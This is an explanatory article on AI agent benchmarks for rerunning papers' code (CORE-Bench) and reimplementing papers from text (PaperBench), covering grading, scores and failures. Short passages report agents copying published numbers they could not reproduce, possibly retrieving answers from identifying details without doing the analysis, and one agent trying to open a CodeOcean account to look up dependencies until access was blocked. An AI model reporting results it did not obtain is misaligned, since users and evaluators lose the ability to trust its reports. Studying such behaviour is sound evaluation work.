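# Rerunning a Paper's Code and Reimplementing the Paper as Tests of AI Agents

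## What does it mean to rerun a paper's code or to reimplement the paper?

Researchers test AI agents on published machine learning papers in two ways. An agent here is a language model that acts on a computer over many steps, running commands, reading the output and editing files. In the first kind of test, the agent receives a paper's code and data, runs the code and reports the resulting numbers. In the second, it receives the paper without the original code and must write the code itself. Each kind of test has its own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on running the original code, while *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) forbids them to look at it.

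### What a paper reports and what its authors release

A typical machine learning paper describes a method and backs it with measurements. SharpZO, a 2025 paper on adapting models that link images to text, reports an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses that number as a target for agents.

The material used to produce such a number rarely fits into the paper. It includes the code, which may cover both training and evaluating the model or only the evaluation, and the data. It also includes the trained weights, the parameters that the model learned, which let others use the model without training it themselves. The code needs an environment to run in, meaning the operating system, the libraries and their versions. Authors can record the environment as a list of library versions or as a Dockerfile, a recipe that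 the program Docker uses to rebuild the same setup on another machine. Finally, the commands that start each experiment are usually in a README file.

Authors differ in how much of this they release. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) describe three common cases: no code at all, trained weights with just enough code to use them, or the training code as well. To see how often each happens, Salunkhe and colleagues ran a classifier agent over a sample of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights, and 13% lacked the code. The last share may grow, since the proportion of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied. When a paper has no public code, anyone who wants to check its result has to write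 their own.

### The two kinds of task

Imagine a short paper whose authors train an image classifier on a public set of leaf photographs. Their idea is to give rare species more weight during training. In the paper's one table, the ordinary classifier gets 81.0% of the test photographs right and the reweighted one 84.2%. The authors publish a folder containing their training script, a README with the command to start it, and a list of the libraries it uses, without version numbers.

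In a **rerun task**, the agent receives a paper's code and data and must run the code and report the results. For the leaf paper, it gets the code folder, the photographs and a question such as "What test accuracy does the reweighted classifier reach?" It reads the README and installs the libraries. The newest version of one library no longer accepts a call in the script, so the agent finds an older version that does. It then runs the command, reads the line in the output file for the reweighted classifier rather than the ordinary one, and answers 84.2%, or perhaps 84.0%, since training involves random choices. The agent doesn't need to know why rare species should weigh more.

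In a **reimplementation task**, the agent receives the paper but not its code, and must write and run its own. It can still download the photographs, but it has to write the code for loading and splitting the data, the model, the weighting formula and the training loop. It also has to build the ordinary classifier, because the paper compares its method with that classifier. Suppose the paper says that it weights each species "by inverse frequency" but doesn't mention that the weight is capped at ten. The agent uses no cap and gets 82.1%. That result alone doesn't show whether the agent's code has a bug, the paper left something out, or the method helps less than reported.

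An agent's score on either kind of task depends on both its language model and its scaffold, which is everything in the agent except the model. Claude Code and Codex CLI are well-known scaffolds. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), whose benchmark is AutoExperiment, divides the scaffold into four parts: the initial prompt, the tools the agent can call, the way it prompts the model at each step, and the way it handles the growing record of past steps. The choice of scaffold matters a good deal. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) had agents reimplement the analyses of 48 social-science papers, and GPT-5.4 did better in the open-source scaffold OpenCode than in Codex CLI, which comes from the model's own developer.

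### "Reproduce" and "replicate"

Most of the literature calls these two acts "reproducing" and "replicating", but authors have used each word for either act. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes "a bewildering range of closely related terms", often with conflicting meanings.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, has switched its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced". It awards badges to papers whose results an independent team has confirmed. Until May 2020, "Results Replicated" meant that the team had used the authors' own materials, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had built everything itself. ACM then swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. It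 didn't change the badges on older papers, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that the team used the authors' materials, while one from 2021 means that it built everything itself.

Kim and colleagues follow ACM's current usage, in which reproduction means running the paper's code and replication means writing new code and running it. Starace and colleagues also use "replicate" for building a paper's experiments from scratch, but they use "reproduce" for one step of that process. After the agent finishes, they run the program it wrote on a fresh machine, and they count a result as replicated only if this run reproduces it. Salunkhe and colleagues use "reproduce" throughout, whether or not the authors released code.

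Even the same researcher can use different terms for the same work. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, coined "independent reproducibility" for getting a paper's results without its authors' code. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) classified that study under "replicability". The 2024 paper reviewed 101 papers that present themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with other teams running the original code, and 15.8% with other teams using new code or data. Much of the rest covered topics such as how to choose between two models.

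Social scientists instead distinguish reproducibility from replicability by whether the data are new. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) defines reproducibility as testing a result on the same data and replicability as testing whether it holds in new data. An agent that rebuilds the leaf classifier on the original photographs is reproducing the paper under these definitions but replicating it under ACM's current ones.

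| Source | Running the authors' code | Writing new code from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, until May 2020 | replicate | reproduce |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduce | replicate |
| Kim and colleagues | reproduce | replicate |
| Starace and colleagues | outside the benchmark | replicate |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | reproduce | reproduce |
| Dreber and Johannesson | reproduce | reproduce, if the data are the same |

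Following Dreber and Johannesson, Kohler and colleagues split same-data work into three types: running the original code on identical data, recovering the results from the paper's description and the same data, and testing whether the results survive other reasonable choices of analysis. They place their own study in the second type and call it re-implementation. The third type falls outside both kinds of agent task because it deliberately departs from the paper's method. For the first two, "rerun" and "reimplement" are the safer words because they name what the agent does and have no second meaning in the badge rules or in economics.

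### What each act can show

Long before AI agents, researchers disagreed about whether rerunning a paper's code or reimplementing the paper was more worth the effort. Buckheit and Donoho (1995), in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, described a package of more than 700 files with which anyone could regenerate the figures in their Stanford group's articles on wavelets, a family of tools for analysing signals. They condensed the geophysicist Jon Claerbout's view into the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the full software environment with the instructions that generated the figures. They argued from experience that where performance depends on exact settings, a figure without its software is like a theorem without its proof. One of them had abandoned a manuscript after a thief took the briefcase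 that held its original figures. In another story, a composite of two real incidents, an author has forgotten which parameters produced a published picture.

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, attacked the machine learning version of this view, the hope that sharing all the code would make results easy to reproduce. He used the two terms in the opposite way to ACM's current definitions: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." His example is the speed of light. In 1671 Rømer inferred from the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io that light takes time to travel. Many of his contemporaries preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its moons. Opinion changed after 1729, when Bradley reached the same conclusion as Rømer from small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Repeating Rømer's observation would not have ruled out the other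 explanations. Drummond therefore argued that a second experiment proves more the more it differs from the first, and that an exact rerun proves the least. He thought the one likely use of an exact rerun was to catch fraud, which he considered too rare to justify the labour.

Raff accepted that released code is valuable but held that a scientifically complete paper should not need it. If nobody can reproduce the results from the text, the authors may have explained the method badly, omitted a small but important detail, or described something other than what their code does. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that published code often differs from the paper's description and can contain mistakes, such as training on test data, that no reader of the paper could see.

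The disagreement depends on what the paper claims. If the leaf paper claims that a certain program scores 84.2%, the program is the evidence, and Buckheit and Donoho are right that without it there is little to examine. If it claims that giving rare species extra weight improves classifiers, the program is one attempt to show this, and the attempt may be flawed. Suppose the original script trained on some of the test photographs by mistake. A rerun still returns 84.2%. Someone who reimplements the method from the text keeps the test photographs separate, and the gain shrinks or disappears. But they need the original script to tell whether the flaw is in the original or in their own code. Kohler and colleagues argue that publications, not code, communicate research and serve as the source of truth. That seems correct for a claim about a method, though it makes the original code more useful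 for diagnosing why results differ.

### How often people succeed

People fail at both tasks often enough to make either a serious test for an agent. For reruns, Siegel and colleagues examined the results of the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which independent researchers tried to reproduce papers from top conferences and journals. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible, and participants fell short on 6 even after talking to the original authors. Siegel and colleagues list the usual obstacles to running released code: authors do not state library versions, the new machine has a different processor or operating system, old libraries clash with new hardware, or results vary from run to run. None of these obstacles is fraud, so Drummond undervalued reruns, but they also have little to do with whether the method works, which was his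 main point.

The best record of people reimplementing papers is Raff's. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement 255 papers, published from 1984 onwards, each of which proposed at least one new method. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He accepted, for example, a speed-up of 300 times where the published claim was 700, and as a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By this standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

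He reproduced all 45 papers that he needed to read only once before he had a working draft of the method, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more readings. He contacted authors about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply and 1 of the other 24. One paper took four and a half years of intermittent work. He rarely suspected that the published results were false. From memory, he blamed the failures on unclear notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and missing hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. He admits that the study is limited because he was the only implementer and picked papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some of the methods were famous enough to have lecture notes.

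The two success rates, 18 of 28 and 162 of 255, are almost identical by coincidence. The papers, the people and the time available all differed, and success meant complete reproduction in one count and reproduction of three quarters of the claims in the other.

Even specialists can easily confuse rerunning a paper's code with reimplementing the paper. Siegel and colleagues support their case for CORE-Bench with a table of studies whose results, according to its caption, failed to reproduce even with data and code provided. The table includes Raff's study of 255 papers, but Raff never consulted the authors' code, and his appendix shows that they had released any for only 136 of the papers. He reproduced 92 of those 136 and 70 of the other 119, a difference that was not significant in his test. His failures were in rebuilding methods from their descriptions, so they cannot show how often released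 code fails to run.

The reproducibility challenge has a similar problem. Siegel and colleagues treat its 2022 results as evidence about released code and data. Kim and colleagues, who chose the papers for AutoExperiment from the same series of challenges, take a successful entry as a sign that someone can rebuild the experiments from the paper alone. Both readings can be right only if some participants ran the authors' code and others wrote their own. In that case, 18 of 28 is a rougher estimate of how often a rerun works than it first appears.

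## What does an agent have to do when it is given the authors' code?

When an agent fails to rerun a paper's code, either the agent or the code may be at fault. To avoid mixing up these causes, Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench, published in September 2024, only from papers whose code they had already run successfully. Other researchers have since corrected the benchmark, extended it to new fields and used it to compare scaffolds.

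### Choosing papers whose code runs

The papers come from CodeOcean, where researchers publish capsules that bundle a paper's code and data with the environment the code needs and a script that runs it. Without a capsule, checking whether a paper's code reruns can take a person a few hours, so using capsules saved Siegel and colleagues most of that work. They narrowed the site's 5,090 capsules down to 90 (37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine). They developed their own agents on 45 of the papers and reported scores on the other 45.

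A capsule had to meet ten criteria. It had to belong to a publicly available paper, come from one of the three fields, use Python or R, and include a README. To limit the time and storage each task needed, the code had to finish in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware, and the capsule had to be smaller than 10 GB. So that the answers could be checked, a fairly simple command had to start the run, the output had to be clearly labeled, and the results had to vary little from run to run. Siegel and colleagues rejected one capsule that gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. Finally, they had to obtain the results on their own machines.

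These criteria remove much of what makes reruns hard in practice, because they exclude papers such as those with a model that takes a week to train or a file missing from the upload. CORE-Bench therefore measures how well an agent reruns a paper when a rerun is possible and takes little compute. It can't be used to estimate how many published papers can be rerun.

### Three levels of help

Siegel and colleagues turned each of the 90 papers into three tasks, for a total of 270. The three tasks for a paper differ only in the material that the agent receives. They share the same questions about the code's output, such as the test accuracy of a network after the tenth epoch or the label on the axis of a plot. Each paper has between one and eight questions, and there are 181 questions in total.

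| Level | What the agent receives | What it must do | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code and data, a Dockerfile and instructions for using it | Run the Docker command, then find the answers | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code and data with a README, but no Dockerfile or run script | Install the libraries, work out the command, run it, then find the answers | 21.5% |

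The same agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, earned all three scores. Its score fell only two points when it had to produce the output with Docker, and another 36 when it had to work without the Dockerfile. For that agent, most of the difficulty of rerunning a paper was in rebuilding the environment and finding the right command.

### The steps of a Hard task

The prompt for a Hard task describes in words which code to run and lists the questions. The agent has to do four things before it finishes the task by writing its answers to a file.

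An agent first has to install what the code needs, and the README may not list it all. Siegel and colleagues print the log of one agent that tried to rerun an epidemic simulation. It found no list of requirements, so it installed two common libraries and started the script, which stopped because a library called network-diffusion was missing. The agent installed the newest version, 0.14.4, but the script stopped again because it used a component from version 0.6 that had since been removed. The agent searched the web for the right version but reached its cost limit before finding it. Siegel and colleagues point out that a person without further documentation would struggle here too.

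The agent then has to work out which command to run. A capsule can hold several scripts and notebooks, and the file that originally started the run is gone. The agent has to match the description in the prompt to one of the scripts and supply any settings that script expects.

Running the command often produces errors unrelated to the research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a PyTorch classifier whose data-loading processes communicate through a socket, a special file on the computer. Linux limits the path of such a file to 108 bytes. The agent's working folder was nested so deeply that the path exceeded this limit, and the program crashed. Several agents found the cause and changed one setting so that the script no longer used separate loading processes. The classifier then ran normally.

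Finally, the agent has to find the answer in the results. Some answers appear as text in the terminal, and others only in a figure. For one question about a p-value, the results folder held more than thirty files, and the right figure was one of the appendix figures. The agent opened two figures from the main text and answered from those. At the Easy level, where the agent only has to read the output, the best agent of 2024 correctly answered 88% of the questions based on text but only 59% of those based on an image.

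*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, the post that launched the benchmark, calls rerunning a paper's code a far more limited task than replication, which can mean repeating experiments on human subjects. It argues that automating reruns would still help authors, reviewers and journals, because experts spend many hours on them.

### How the answers become a score

An agent solves a task only if it answers every question correctly. The main score, task accuracy, is the share of tasks the agent solves. Each task has at least one question that an agent can't pass by guessing, usually one that calls for a number.

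Numbers need a tolerance, since some programs give slightly different results each time. Siegel and colleagues ran each capsule three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval from the three results. This is the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time, assuming that results follow a normal distribution. The code that Nadgir and colleagues published for the calculation corresponds to this formula:

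mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs and s is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and grows as n shrinks. For three runs it is 4.30.

Suppose the three manual runs give accuracies of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. Their mean is 0.81 and their standard deviation is 0.01. The square root of 1 + 1/3 is about 1.155, so the margin is 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.05. An agent's answer counts as correct if it lies between 0.76 and 0.86.

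That band is much wider than the spread of the runs themselves, because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much a program's results vary. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would give a margin of about 0.024. A wide band can let a wrong answer through. If the reweighted classifier in the leaf paper averaged 84.2% over three runs with a standard deviation of one point, the band would run from about 79% to 89%, and an agent that mistakenly reported the ordinary classifier's 81.0% would pass.

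This rarely matters in CORE-Bench, because only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the other numerical questions, the three runs agree, so the standard deviation is zero and the band is a single value. The grader then rejected answers that differed from that value only by rounding. Nobody noticed this error until agents became good enough to reach the right answer regularly.

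The target is always the code's output, even if the paper prints a different result. Suppose the leaf paper's authors cleaned up their script after submission, and it now always returns 83.9% although their table still shows 84.2%. CORE-Bench would then count 83.9% as correct and 84.2% as wrong. Siegel and colleagues chose this target deliberately because they wanted to know whether agents can obtain what the code produces, not whether the paper reports it accurately.

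Agents that can see the paper sometimes copy a published number that they can't reproduce from the files. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten questions that nobody could answer from the supplied files, because data or code was missing. The correct response was to report this, and Claude Code and Codex CLI both did so every time when they had only the files. When the researchers added the paper as a PDF, accuracy on these questions fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex CLI, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead.

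### From 21% to nearly every task

The best agent of 2024 was CORE-Agent, which Siegel and colleagues adapted from AutoGPT, an open-source general-purpose agent. They spent a few days adding hints, such as to install dependencies before running any code, and an automatic check of the answer file. With GPT-4o, CORE-Agent solved 21% of the Hard tasks and AutoGPT solved 7%.

It was also inconsistent, solving 31% of the 45 test tasks at least once in three attempts but only 9% all three times. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59, and raising the spending cap from $4 to $10 increased accuracy on the development papers only from 26% to 31%. One agent tried to open an account on CodeOcean to look up the missing dependencies, but its browser couldn't display the site. Siegel and colleagues later blocked access to the site.

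*SUPER* (Bogin and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, found similar weakness. It tested agents on 45 tasks from little-known repositories, mostly for research on language. Where possible, the tasks went beyond rerunning the code and required the agent to use a dataset or model that the documentation didn't cover. An answer had to be within 0.01 of an expert's. Agents also got partial credit for reaching landmarks, such as the line a program prints when training ends, so that an agent that nearly finished would score higher than one that never started. GPT-4o, the best model, solved 16.3% of the tasks. Bogin and colleagues then created 152 smaller problems by removing single steps from the experts' solutions, and the best agent solved 46.1% of those. That agent was better at fixing a specific error than at working out how a repository fitted together.

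CORE-Bench scores rose through 2025 as new models appeared. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run, the highest score with the CORE-Agent scaffold was 51%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the same scaffold, but 78% when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the CORE-Bench team, ran it in Claude Code.

Carlini also noticed that the grader had rejected good answers. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, checked them with his colleagues and reported the results in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Grading problems affected eight tasks, some because of tiny numerical differences and others because a vague question had more than one reasonable answer. The team dropped a ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer exists. After these corrections,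 the agent had solved 42 of the remaining 44 tasks, or 95%.

Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original benchmark, then went through the logs systematically. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks. In one, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the official answer was the lowest. They also found 20 tasks whose answers an agent could get from files shipped with the code. They removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks and a more lenient grader.

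The researchers also found that three manual runs could miss variation in a script's answer. In one task, all three runs had given the same answer. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, the researchers ran the script twice more and the answer changed.

The corrections didn't bring the scores down. On v1.1, CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and the runners-up, all in Codex CLI, missed one task each (97.4%). Nadgir and colleagues consider the top five agents statistically indistinguishable. That is hard to dispute, because a perfect score on so few tasks is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%.

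To check whether agents had merely adapted to the benchmark's fields, Nadgir and colleagues built a second suite of 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. They ran 12 versions of Codex CLI on it, with different models and settings. Two versions solved every task, and the lowest score was 84%. The agents' success therefore carries over to new subjects, though the second suite has the same structure and short running times as the original.

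Agents can be accurate without knowing when they are right. In repeated runs on v1.1, five Codex CLI agents passed 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell when commands failed along the way, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was correct. Users therefore can't rely on these agents' stated doubts to find the few wrong answers.

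### What the remaining failures reveal

Nadgir and colleagues ran Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in different scaffolds on v1.1. Of the 390 attempts, 56 failed, and the researchers used a language model to sort these failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Ran out of time on repeated fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
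| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Could not install a dependency | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading an image or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ran out of time on a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

In 2024, agents on Hard tasks often got stuck on dependencies before the code produced anything. By 2026, the largest single cause of failure was reporting the wrong number after the code had produced results. In one task, the code for a benchmark of drug-sensitivity predictions computes four scores of the same type. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent computed all four but reported the wrong one. Problems installing and repairing software still caused at least 20 failures, counting dependency errors and time lost on repeated fixes.

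The scaffold has a large effect on both kinds of failure. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort solved 95% of v1.1 in Codex CLI and 51% in CORE-Agent. Codex CLI solved 18 of the 19 tasks that this model failed in CORE-Agent, in at least one of its settings. CORE-Agent sometimes ended a run early because of the format of the model's output. It also steered the model towards images, and GPT-5.4 read its answer from a rendered figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex CLI runs. Reading figures worked well when the original code had run cleanly, but succeeded only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

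Codex CLI mostly repaired the authors' code and ran it, which succeeded far more often than rewriting it. The Hard tasks therefore seem to test mainly whether an agent can work carefully and persistently with someone else's program, and the scaffold can make an agent more or less likely to do so.

No scaffold is best for every model, however. CORE-Agent produced both the 51% and the only perfect score. Part of its success may come from having more time, since Nadgir and colleagues gave it five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had already fixed the PyTorch crash and computed the right answer when time ran out. The version of a scaffold also matters. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in one release of Codex CLI than in a later one, which issued fewer commands and stopped sooner.

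### Rerunning papers outside the benchmark

CodeOcean requires authors to package their environments, so its capsules are unusually tidy. Alizadeh and colleagues tested agents on less orderly material. They collected 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, most with code in ordinary online repositories, and wrote 221 questions about them. Except for ten questions with missing material, they kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, so most questions had a definite answer. They also blocked web searches and removed anything that identified the paper.

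Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got every question right for 78% of the papers, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex for 36%. The same model in Codex CLI had scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench v1.1. Codex CLI's failures here came largely from missing R packages and from scripts that point to folders on the authors' own computers, problems that Claude Code repaired in every case. The files were less tidy here, and the agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested could also use the web, so the drop shows how much a high score can depend on good packaging and outside help. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), where the whole task is to build a working environment for research code, incomplete installation and version conflicts were again the main causes of failure.

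Alizadeh and colleagues also reran the 28 social-science papers of CORE-Bench. Claude Code and Codex CLI both answered every question correctly. When the researchers removed titles, authors' names and other identifying details, Claude Code got 81% of the papers fully right and Codex CLI 69%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents had used those details to retrieve or infer answers without reproducing the analysis. Alternatively, the removed details may have included clues about how to run the code. Codex CLI had completed every paper before the change but failed to get a result on 20% of them afterward, which is consistent with either explanation.

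Newer papers that need more computation are even harder. The strongest agent Salunkhe and colleagues tested reproduced only 41% of machine learning papers whose authors had released code, data and weights.

### How much an agent helps a person

Benchmark scores don't measure whether an agent saves anyone time. Nadgir and colleagues measured that in a small randomized experiment with 20 papers, ten from machine learning and ten from social science. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, each reran one chosen result from each of ten papers, using Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 for five papers and only ordinary web search for the other five. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind, and each of the 50 sessions was limited to three hours.

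Nadgir and colleagues estimated that sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one (p = 0.002). They used a regression on the logarithm of the duration, with a separate term for each paper and each person to account for differences in difficulty and speed. The estimate probably understates how much time the agent saved, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit and no session with an agent did.

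In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the person only started the machine and the agent, and the agent did the rest. The researchers said the agent helped set up the environment in all 25 sessions, run the code in 23, and find the main scripts in 20. They mentioned help with interpreting intermediate results in only six.

Some human interventions prevented large mistakes. One agent used the wrong sample of the data until its user told it to consult the paper. Another estimated that training all 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days, stopped to ask, and agreed with its user to use the released trained models instead. A third tried to fix a crash before proposing the older version of R specified in the README, and its user noted that following the README from the start would have saved more than half an hour.

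The difference in accuracy was smaller than the difference in speed. With an agent, 18 of 25 sessions matched the published result, exactly or within the prediction interval. Without an agent, 15 did, and five of the ten failures were sessions that ran out of time. Unlike in CORE-Bench, the target was the number in the paper, and the agent knew that number from the start. The instructions forbade changes to the scientific logic of the code, but a match is weaker evidence of a faithful rerun when the agent knows the answer than when the answer is hidden.

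The experiment has other limits, most of which Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were study authors and knew when they were using an agent, so they may have wanted it to succeed. The machine learning papers had all won awards and may have had better documentation than most. As in CORE-Bench, the researchers chose only results they expected to take less than 45 minutes to compute. The timing also doesn't account for how much more a person learns about the code, the data and the paper by getting the code running without an agent.

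## What does an agent have to do when it is given only the paper?

When an agent has to write the code itself, testers have to grade a whole codebase instead of checking a few numbers against known answers. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, is the main benchmark for this task.

### From the paper to a script

Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the Spotlight and Oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two categories reserved for a small share of the conference's papers. Like the CORE-Bench team, they kept only papers that gave an agent a fair chance. They excluded papers that lacked a substantial experiment, were too vague to implement, or needed several machines, new data from human subjects or a closed model such as GPT-4. They then contacted the research teams behind 42 papers, and 20 teams agreed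 to help.

PaperBench gives an agent slightly more than the published text, because even a good paper leaves things out. For each paper, the team wrote a short addendum with the authors' clarifications and a note of which parts the agent can ignore. An addendum to the leaf paper would state that the species weight is capped at ten.

The agent receives the paper, the addendum and a page of instructions. It works in a Linux container with one A10 graphics card, and it can browse the web, download public datasets and models, and spend up to $1,000 on OpenAI's models if an experiment needs them. It may not look at the authors' code or any other source banned for that paper. In the main experiment, it had 12 hours.

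The agent must submit a code repository of at most 1 GB, including a script called reproduce.sh that runs every experiment from start to finish. Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine, run the script, and keep its log and all the files it writes. A table of numbers that the agent saved during its own session doesn't count.

The instructions give the example of a toy paper in which the experiment is to count the letter r in "strawberry" and the result is three. A good submission is a short counting program and a reproduce.sh that installs Python, runs the program and saves the answer. The grader checks separately that the program is correct, that the script ran it and that the saved answer is 3.

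### The rubric

Each paper has its own rubric, which the agent doesn't see. The rubric is a tree of requirements. The top is the whole task, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the lowest items are single requirements that a submission either meets or fails. Two engineers drafted each rubric and then revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took weeks per paper. They split requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes.

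The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 lowest-level items of three kinds:

- **Code written** (3,674 items): the source code contains a correct implementation of some part of the paper.
- **Code executed** (4,076 items): reproduce.sh actually ran a given experiment.
- **Result matched** (566 items): the output of that run agrees with a finding in the paper.

Every item and branch has a weight that reflects its importance to the paper, not its difficulty. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top of the tree is the submission's replication score.

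Here is a small rubric for the leaf paper. Suppose the agent overlooks the addendum's line about the cap. Its reweighted classifier then gets 82.1%, only about one point more than the ordinary classifier.

| Branch and its weight | Item and its weight | Kind | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (1) | Code trains a classifier that weights all species equally (1) | Code written | Yes |
| | The script trains it and records its accuracy (1) | Code executed | Yes |
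| Reweighted classifier (3) | Code weights each species by inverse frequency (2) | Code written | Yes |
| | Code caps the weight at ten (1) | Code written | No |
| | The script trains it and records its accuracy (1) | Code executed | Yes |
| Comparison (2) | Reweighting adds about three points of accuracy (1) | Result matched | No |

The ordinary classifier's branch scores 2/2, or 100%. The reweighted classifier's branch scores (2 + 0 + 1)/4, or 75%, and the comparison scores 0%. The replication score is therefore (1 × 100% + 3 × 75% + 2 × 0%)/6, or about 54%.

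Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly, including the cap, but omits reproduce.sh. A submission without this script fails every item about execution or results. The three branches score 50%, 75% and 0%, for a total of about 46%, even though the agent delivered no numerical results.

Starace and colleagues deliberately included all three kinds of item. A submission that matches all the results has by definition replicated the paper, but a rubric made up only of results would give no credit for partial progress. Correct code would produce the right results, but nobody can be sure that code is correct without running it.

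For most of the items about results, the agent has to reproduce a pattern. One is met only if removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup. According to the instructions, results should follow the paper's general trends within "a reasonable margin of error". Unlike CORE-Bench, PaperBench has no formula for the tolerance, so the grader decides what is close enough.

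The rubric for one paper on generative models has 69 items, and the rubric for one on neural networks that solve differential equations has 1,963. A longer rubric doesn't give a paper more weight in the main score, which is the plain average of the 20 replication scores.

### The judge

A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM judge, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini in their main experiments. The judge grades each item separately. It receives the paper, the addendum, the item and the files most relevant to it, and returns a 0 or a 1 with its reasons. For code items it sees the source code but not the output, and for result items the reverse. Grading one submission costs about $66.

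To check the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the two sets of grades. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect grader and falls when the grader passes bad work or fails good work. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It scored 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. The lower score on code matters because agents earned almost all of their credit on code items.

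### What agents and people scored in 2025

Starace and colleagues ran each of six models three times per paper in a simple scaffold called BasicAgent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average replication score, 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored 6% or less.

They then switched to IterativeAgent, a scaffold that has no command for ending the task early and prompts the model for only the next step at each turn. With it, o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%. An extended run of 36 hours brought o1's score to 26.0%.

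Scores for each kind of item show where agents lost points. The human figures come from the baseline experiment described below, which covered only three papers.

| Attempt | Code written | Code executed | Result matched | Replication score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
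| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

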